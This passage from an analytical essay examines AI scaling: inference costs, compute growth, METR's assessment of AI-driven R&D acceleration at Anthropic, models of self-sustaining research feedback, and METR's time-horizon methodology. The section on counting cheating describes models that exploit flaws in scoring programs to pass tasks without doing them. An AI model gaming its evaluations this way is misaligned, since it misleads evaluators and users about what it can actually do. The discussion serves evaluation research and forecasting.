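Epoch's other objection is that the cost of a given ability falls quickly. Part of this fall comes from the price per token, which dropped more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The lower price per token is not enough to answer Ord, because a reasoning model may use many more tokens for each task.

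The price per task is therefore more relevant. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematical problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch estimates that the price of a given task generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

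Cheaper chips and smaller models account for some of this. Developers also train models to reason more briefly. For instance, Meta penalised Muse Spark during RL for using too many reasoning tokens, according to *Life After Llama*.

But the best models can stay expensive even as the price of matching last year's models falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell very fast, but that much of the progress on those benchmarks required more expensive models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that a shortage of compute could raise the price of the best models even as cheaper ones catch up. A company that always needs the newest model would then keep paying the costs Ord describes.

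Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* may be the most useful reply to Ord. Cost per task has risen partly because the tasks have become larger. An agent uses more tokens for a week's work than for an hour's, just as a person would charge more. Redwood Research argues that the agent's cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost up to a certain task length, and that better models extend this range. Beyond that length, extra compute helps less and less, and Ord's concern applies only to this part of the spending.

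### Training on expensive answers

Developers can also pay for extra inference during training so that users need less of it later. 80,000 Hours describes how a developer might have a model attempt 100,000 mathematical problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. The developer might pay once for a thousand attempts at each problem, but if the next model can solve such problems at the first attempt, its users pay for only one.

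This weakens Ord's claim that users must pay for inference gains every time. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* lists training data from inference-boosted models among the possibilities Ord himself raises. Epoch describes a related method, distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's reasoning. It cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in costs may overstate the real one.

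The method also requires a way to tell which solutions are correct. Training the next model on 100,000 unchecked business plans would mostly teach it to write more plans of the same quality.

### What the data of 2026 settle

Ord was right that developers would not be able to keep scaling up RL with little increase in total training compute. 80,000 Hours reported in October 2026 that RL had come to use most training compute, so it can now grow only about as fast as the total.

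So far, progress has not slowed as a result. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about the research group METR's measurements, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for much the same reason as Ord. But between August 2025 and September 2026 the best ECI score rose slightly faster than its average rate since 2024. Better pretraining probably contributed. The large improvement in OpenAI's base models in 2026 is evidence against Ord's claim that pretraining had stalled and that inference was the remaining way to scale.

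His exchange rate between RL and inference remains uncertain. Meta's curves use training steps and don't compare them with inference compute, and Cheng and colleagues worked with models far smaller than OpenAI's. The evidence on cost is better. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen fast enough that a high initial price is unlikely to keep an ability out of use for long, if the benchmark reflects the ability.

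That proviso matters most for open-ended work. Ord argues that RL mainly improves abilities that have verifiable rewards and that companies care enough to train, so benchmark scores have become a poorer guide to other abilities. Khatri and colleagues measured mathematics and programming and left agents for later research, so their curves cannot show whether he is right.

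## How much compute explains, and how long its growth can last

Pretraining and RL both need ever more compute to keep improving models. The third premise of the argument for scaling is that physical compute, or the efficiency with which it is used, will keep growing for long enough. Money, chips and electricity limit the growth of physical compute. Efficiency gains depend on research, which AI models now seem to be speeding up considerably.

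### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If a new training method reaches last year's performance with a third of the compute, a developer with the same chips has three times as much effective compute as before.

The gain in efficiency is much harder to measure than the number of chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts it at about 3.5-fold a year, in line with a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI considers the existing estimates extremely uncertain and warns that relaxing some of their statistical assumptions could change some of them nearly tenfold. The table shows how much the efficiency estimate matters if physical compute grows fourfold a year, as 80,000 Hours assumes. The last column gives the share of the growth, on a logarithmic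 scale, that comes from physical compute.

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from physical compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6-fold | 77% |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 56% |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 38% |
| 30-fold | 120-fold | 29% |

The estimates vary so much because researchers mostly have to work with models that companies have already trained, and across those models compute grew as algorithms improved. Suppose the error on a benchmark halves in a year in which compute grows fourfold. The data fit both a strong effect of compute, with little left for algorithms to explain, and a weaker effect with a large algorithmic gain, so the estimate depends on which effect the researcher assumes.

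Some small recent models match much larger old ones, which should help separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. But many small models learned from the output of a large one, and their compute totals leave out the compute used to train it. An estimate that relies on them may therefore measure how little compute a developer needs to catch up with an existing model, which is easier than advancing beyond it.

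Epoch AI raises two further doubts. Most of the gain may come from better data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it. And much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. For example, a new design might save nothing on a small model, half the compute on a medium one and three quarters on a large one. As developers moved from medium to large models, efficiency would seem to double without any new invention. If they stopped building larger models, these gains would stop too.

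### Ideas need experiments

Algorithms also depend on compute because researchers have to test their ideas. A change that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one, so a convincing test can take a lot of compute, as Khatri and colleagues' comparison of RL methods did. Developers call the compute they use for such experiments R&D compute, to distinguish it from the compute used in a model's final training run.

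Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes having less compute as a huge handicap for smaller AI companies, partly because it makes experiments harder to run. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Smaller companies can make up some of the difference by learning from the leaders' models, but a leader has no more advanced models to learn from.

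So efficiency is only partly a substitute for chips. If developers could no longer buy more compute, efficiency would also grow more slowly, so the shares in the table understate how much progress depends on physical compute. The size of this effect depends on whether research is short of compute to run experiments or of people to design them. If it is short of people, AI models that do some of the researchers' work could speed up progress even without more chips.

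### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

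METR had access to data that outsiders almost never see. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency in pretraining and RL, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

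The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

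The confidence interval covers noise in the scores but not the analysts' choices. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of when the acceleration starts can matter even more when few models come after it. When Anthropic fitted its own trend in April 2026, it estimated that growth was 1.9 times as fast after a break at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast after a break at the next model, Opus 4.6. METR's later models reduce this problem by extending the period after the break.

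Epoch's public index also appears to conflict with this acceleration, because its best score has risen fairly steadily since September 2024. One reason is that the public index contains only released models. In thezvi, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that the acceleration is visible only if you include the models that companies keep for internal use. The mix of tests may matter too. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

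A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Outsiders have no good way to choose between these explanations.

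METR lists other ways its estimate could be wrong. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and AECI consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check. In the other direction, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated improvements in real-world effects. METR is also unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-specified tasks. This is a serious gap when judging whether a model could found a company, because a model could improve twice as fast at programming puzzles without getting any better at choosing a product.

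### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement for much of the case. It adds that the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that its own researchers disagreed about it.

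Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible. A company about to sell shares to the public might also want investors to hear that its progress had doubled, but there are signs that Anthropic had previously understated the acceleration.

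In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

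The small difference between 1.97 and 2 can decide whether Anthropic has reached a limit it set for itself. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

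### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80% according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but with great uncertainty. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic's progress would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR thinks other causes were probably important in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

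AI contributes mainly by assisting researchers. METR heard that fully autonomous contributions were still minor, but it saw signs that they would soon become more important. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The estimates could easily be too high. For example, someone who uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of 12 may forget that they would never have made it without AI.

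Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition. AI makes employees four times as productive if the company would be just as happy to give it up and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the code is as good and concise as before. For example, if output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. Others at METR disagree with his modelling and conclusion. His condition is also hard to meet, because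 agents can easily write long code for things that hardly matter.

Even if researchers really are much more productive, progress need not accelerate by the same factor, because their experiments still take compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour a weight of about 0.67 in research and R&D compute the remaining 0.33. If the same weights apply at Anthropic, and if doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, the formula is:

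progress ∝ labour^0.67 × R&D compute^0.33

Labour includes the work of people and of AI. Doubling labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.67, or 1.59. Doubling both labour and R&D compute doubles the rate, with labour contributing 67% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and R&D compute 33%. AI's share is smaller than 67% if the company has also hired more people, falling to 58%, for instance, if hiring accounts for a 10% increase in labour.

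The formula can also be used to roughly check the employees' claims. The company would need 2.6 times as much labour to make progress 1.9 times as fast through labour alone. A real 12-fold increase in labour would make progress 5.3 times as fast, well above METR's range. Either the employees exaggerate or the formula gives labour too much weight.

METR rules out only faster growth in training compute. Compute for experiments can grow at a different rate, so it could still explain part of the acceleration, but only to the extent that its growth has sped up. It was presumably growing fast before October 2025 too, yet progress was steady then, because each new improvement tends to take more effort to find than the last.

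Dividing the credit between AI and compute is also somewhat arbitrary, because each helps the other. A model that spots a bad experiment before anyone runs it saves compute, so its contribution could be counted under either heading. The claim that AI accounts for a large part of the acceleration seems well supported, but the public evidence cannot settle whether that part is nearer half or 80%.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

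If better models make research faster, and faster research makes better models, progress might continue to accelerate without any more chips. Whether it does depends on how quickly the ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues give a standard economic model of research in which the efficiency of algorithms, A, eventually grows at this rate:

growth of A = r × [(1 − a) × growth of experimental compute + a × growth of labour]

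Growth rates here are logarithmic, so fourfold growth a year counts as twice as fast as twofold growth. The weight a is the importance of labour relative to compute. The return on research is r, which means that if both inputs double, A eventually increases by a factor of 2^r. For OpenAI, a is about 0.67, as above, and Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for r.

If AI does all the research and the amount of useful labour grows in proportion to A, doubling A also doubles labour, which raises A by a further factor of 2^(0.95 × 0.67), or about 1.55. The next gain is only about 1.3-fold, and later ones are smaller still. With fixed compute, the initial doubling eventually becomes a nearly sevenfold increase, and then growth stops. The feedback greatly increases the effect of any outside improvement, but it cannot sustain growth on its own.

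The result changes if improving algorithms by a factor of A increases useful labour by more than A. This could happen because better models are worth more than additional copies of the old ones. A hundred average programmers may be unable to find a bug that one excellent programmer finds in a day. With these estimates, the feedback sustains itself if useful labour grows faster than A^1.57. Nobody has accurately measured the actual exponent, and modest changes in r or a would move the threshold. With r = 1.5 and the same a, for example, labour growing in proportion to A would be just enough.

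The model may overstate the value of AI labour, because it allows more labour to make up for less compute without limit. A thousand brilliant researchers with a single chip would not get far. AI researchers also run on chips, which then aren't available for experiments. However, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data over the next 12 months, which supports the case for self-sustaining progress. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

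METR's data cannot show whether the recent acceleration is self-reinforcing or would fade if compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's compute grew throughout. So even if AI was the main cause of the acceleration, how long compute can keep growing still matters.

### Money, chips and electricity

OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI converts this to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If all of them ran a single training run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 5.9 × 10²⁷ operations. This matches the third row of the table of predicted losses, a 10,000-fold increase over Chinchilla. OpenAI would not do this, because it needs chips for its customers and experiments, but the figure is a rough upper limit for one company.

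The last row of that table requires 100 times as much compute. A developer would reach that level in 3.3 years if its compute grew fourfold a year, 6.6 years if it grew twofold, and more than 11 years if it grew 1.5-fold.

The fourfold rate would soon become extremely expensive. At the last row, a run of the same length would need 170 million H100-equivalents. Even if each cost only $20,000, including the building and its power supply, a single developer would have to spend $3.4 trillion. Epoch reports that global capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and thinks that sharply accelerating compute production would require dramatic economic changes.

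The same problem appears in yearly spending. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, quadrupling the world's supply of compute annually would require spending to almost triple each year, from $1 trillion to about $8 trillion in two years and $23 trillion in three. The last figure is roughly a fifth of the world economy's annual output. Revenue from AI might pay for one or two more years of growth at this pace, but it is hard to see how it could pay for five.

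Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the total supply for a while. Epoch estimates that most AI compute probably goes to other uses, so these developers could buy or rent a larger share, but they can make that gain only once. If they had a fifth of the supply and somehow acquired all of it, their compute would grow fivefold, which is less than 14 months of fourfold annual growth.

Electricity is a similar limit. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling, 170 million of them would draw 170 gigawatts, or about a third of average electricity use in the United States. More efficient chips would draw less power, and a developer could spread its data centres across several countries, but it would still have to wait for power plants, grid connections and transformers, some of which take longer to build than a data centre.

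These lead times make the near future fairly predictable. Most of the chips that will train the models of 2027 are already on order, and the data centers that will house them are under construction. A change in investor confidence in 2026 would therefore affect training a year or two later. After chips arrive, researchers must still run experiments and then the final training before they can release a model that benefits from them.

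Data could become scarce as well. In the worked example, training takes 140 trillion tokens in the third row and 1,400 trillion in the last. Developers can reuse text, generate more with existing models or move compute to RL, where the model learns from its own attempts. These substitutes work best where a program can check the output, so a shortage of good human data would probably hurt performance on open-ended work more than on mathematics or programming.

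Epoch's earlier judgement that growth could continue until 2030 is compatible with these figures only if spending increases enormously or the yearly growth rate declines. A gradual decline seems more likely than a sudden stop. In the projections that Whitfill and colleagues use, OpenAI expected its compute to grow at close to the past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

### What slower growth in compute would do

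Whitfill and colleagues try to calculate how much such a decline would delay progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. Their model begins with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth of A = r × growth of E

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. F is whatever relationship connects effective compute with the time horizon. The second equation is the earlier research model without labour, so experiments alone improve algorithms.

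The growth rate of Y is then the growth rate of A × C multiplied by a number, g, that measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as total R&D compute, which here includes the final training runs, the result is:

growth of Y = g × (1 + r) × growth of total R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at roughly constant rates. According to the equation, g must then have been constant too. If g remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

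They estimate g at about 0.45. With r at 0.95, g × (1 + r) is about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold each year, the time horizon then grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months, as it did over those years. It doubles about every 14 months if compute only doubles each year.

The researchers tested whether g is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms, so only compute differs. The time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families.

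The line levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter. When the researchers used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to correct for this, the single slope explained 95%. However, the test covered only two model families, and the researchers had to infer Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks. They do not regard the test as decisive.

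Combining the model with OpenAI's projections implies long delays. An AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the trend. The most demanding milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slow growth. If growth falls to a third of its previous rate in 2028, a milestone that was one year away takes three years, and one that was three years away takes nine.

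These dates depend on OpenAI's projections from 2025, and a company that earns more than it expected can buy more compute than it planned. The decision to leave labour out of the model is more fundamental, because it rules out self-sustaining progress from the start, as the researchers say themselves. When they add human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI grew 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI does the research, labour can grow much faster than human staff do.

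METR's assessment is evidence against the simple version of the model, in which experiments are the only input that matters. In that version, AI assistance could have accelerated Anthropic's progress only by making better use of the same experiments. Todd notes that the time horizon has also grown faster since 2024, and Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on three of four measures of capability. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, but longer reasoning, heavier use of RL and growth in inference compute came so close together that Epoch can't separate their effects.

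An acceleration caused by a new method does not refute the link between compute and progress. RL on reasoning may have been a single large improvement, after which the old relationship returns at a higher level. The link can also survive a moderate amount of AI assistance, and would break only if feedback exceeded the threshold. In the research model, if AI does all the work and labour grows in proportion to A, algorithms still improve in proportion to the growth of experimental compute over the long run. They improve from a much higher level, but their growth fades if compute stops growing.

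So if growth in compute slowed around 2030, progress would probably slow too, though by less than Whitfill and colleagues predict. That may happen only after AI assistance has brought several years of progress forward. There is little direct evidence either way, because no leading developer has had to keep improving its models for long without more compute.

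## Task length as a measure of autonomy

The ECI has arbitrary units, but the time horizon, which Whitfill and colleagues used, measures AI ability in hours of skilled human work. METR introduced this measure for software tasks in March 2025, and its chart of rising time horizons is perhaps the best-known evidence that AI is approaching autonomous engineering. Much of the dispute about the chart is over what those hours mean.

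### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR times software engineers as they attempt the tasks, usually with about four attempts per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR could not get a usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and that it uses an expert's figure for those.

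The AI model gets the same instructions and attempts each task several times. METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task with human time t, and the logarithm on the left is natural. A higher α means a more capable model, while β sets how quickly p falls with each doubling of t. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that no single family dominates the fit.

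The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5. At that point the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. For the 80% horizon, the left side is 1.386, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.386)/β.

The following example uses invented results for a model that makes ten attempts at each of five task lengths.

| Human time | Successes in 10 attempts (invented) | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
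| 4 minutes | 10 | 99% |
| 16 minutes | 9 | 92% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 64% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 3 | 21% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 0 | 4% |

The best fit has α = 6.19 and β = 0.936. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) = 2^6.61, or about 98 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 35 minutes. The 50% horizon is a point on the fitted curve, and no task in the example takes exactly 98 minutes.

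### What a 16-hour horizon means

In May 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Many readers instead took the estimate to mean that the model could work unattended for 16 hours at any job.

But the 16 hours are the human's working time. METR does not count how long the model takes, which may be much less. The model also fails in half of its attempts at tasks that long, and all the tasks involve software and have clear instructions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the figure does not imply the model can do most things a human does in 16 hours, such as watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly.

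Agents can also sometimes finish jobs far longer than the horizon. Supervised agents did so when they translated Bun, a job they could split into many smaller parts and test one at a time. A long job of this kind may be easier for agents than a short one that they cannot divide or check.

Marcus mainly objects that success half the time is a low bar, since the chief problem with these models has been reliability. Requiring a higher success rate can shorten the horizon considerably. On METR's first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes.

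That last figure is probably too pessimistic. METR's standard method fits a separate β for each model, so a few odd failures on short tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian compared this method with a version, first tried at METR, that gives all models the same β. The shared-β version better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit by 11 of 12 measures. It makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so some of the variation in that fraction under the standard method is likely to be noise.

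A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds on about half of five-hour tasks, but it tends to succeed or fail consistently on each one. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts at a task were independent draws from the fitted curve, all of a model's attempts at it would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In METR's data, the outcomes matched 83% of the time. Users can therefore rely on the model more if they learn which tasks it can do, but retrying a failed task helps less.

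### The series up to early 2026

METR's original paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The first five rows of the table come from that release, and the last two are later estimates on the same tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
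|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

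The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow about sevenfold at the first rate and 17-fold at the second.

The measured pace also depends on which tasks are used. For models released since 2023, the original tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days. Revising the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and admits that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

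### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for 5 of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. This mattered little while models failed at most long tasks, but METR can locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails often enough. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks were nearly saturated by early 2026.

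This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. Cotra (2026) works at METR and thinks its software benchmarks are among the best available, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Her colleague David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee (2026), the journalist who quotes him in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

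Testing models on more long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

METR calculates its intervals as if the human times were exact, so the intervals don't account for errors in those times. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the average. If two engineers finish a task in three hours and two others give up after ten, the task counts as three hours long.

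*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two engineers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

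So the trend is much more reliable than any single value. Even if the level of the curve were wrong by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, the date at which models reach a given horizon would shift by only about five months at the pace since 2023. This assumes that the error is the same for short and long tasks.

An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time more. Suppose the horizon appears to double four times, from 1 hour to 16, but METR's time estimates for the longest tasks are twice the true values. The horizon has then doubled only three times, to 8 hours, and the true doubling time is a third longer. The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make its estimates for those tasks too low, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

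A model's measured horizon also depends on the agent software around it. When METR switched from its own testing system to one developed by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9 minutes to 6 and o3's fell from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of this is chance, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

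### How to count cheating

A model can get a high score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR revised or removed some tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 partly because models could cheat on them easily. METR still has to decide how to count the remaining cheating, and that decision can change a strong model's result considerably.

Suppose a stronger model attempts tasks of the same five lengths as in the invented example. It succeeds in all its attempts at the three shortest lengths, in 9 out of 10 at four hours and in 7 out of 10 at 17 hours. The fitted 50% horizon is about 31 hours. METR then discovers that three of the seven successes at 17 hours were cheats. The horizon falls to about 14 hours if METR counts those three attempts as failures, or to about 20 hours if it leaves them out.

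An employer would count a cheating attempt as a failure, because the model has not done the job. But a researcher who wants to know what the model can do might prefer to leave the attempt out, since the model could perhaps have solved the task honestly. The result is so sensitive to this choice because the model rarely fails at shorter tasks, so three attempts out of 50 decide where the curve crosses 50%. With many more tasks longer than 17 hours, the same three attempts would matter much less.

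### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

METR's chart gives every doubling of the horizon the same height. This makes sense if doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount, which METR assumes in its formula. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on results from 26 models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures.

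Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time taken. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

This mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons lay in the flat region. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. A growth rate measured from GPT-4 onward includes a stretch where gains came easily, but recent growth has been just as fast without it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, nine months apart, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, or one doubling every 3.7 months. This estimate is crude because it uses only two models, but both are well above the flat region.

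Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They estimated each model's ability without converting it into time, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown but have a misleading time axis between 2 and 30 minutes.

Their result matters more for tasks longer than the longest ones, which take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond that point. If most month-long projects break up into day-long pieces that an agent can test separately, the curve might flatten, and horizons would rise sharply with little improvement in the models. If such projects depend on early decisions whose effects show only weeks later, the curve might become much steeper. Nobody can tell from the trend up to 16 hours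 which is more likely.

### What automatic scoring leaves out

METR's own paper lists ways the tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin quotes the list. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves other agents to coordinate or compete with, few require the model to use a scarce resource sparingly, and in very few do mistakes have severe consequences. Someone running a company has to deal with open-ended problems, other agents, scarce resources and severe consequences for mistakes.

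RL also needs automatic scoring, so METR's tasks are similar in form to those on which developers train their models. A rise in the horizon could then reflect heavy training on this kind of task, with little improvement elsewhere. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon greatly overstates how long a real research task an AI can complete. Benchmark designers need tasks that they can score mechanically, he writes, so they end up with clear-cut tasks and leave out the messier parts of real work. Internal figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are consistent with his argument. In October 2026, the company's agents completed only 35% of research tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

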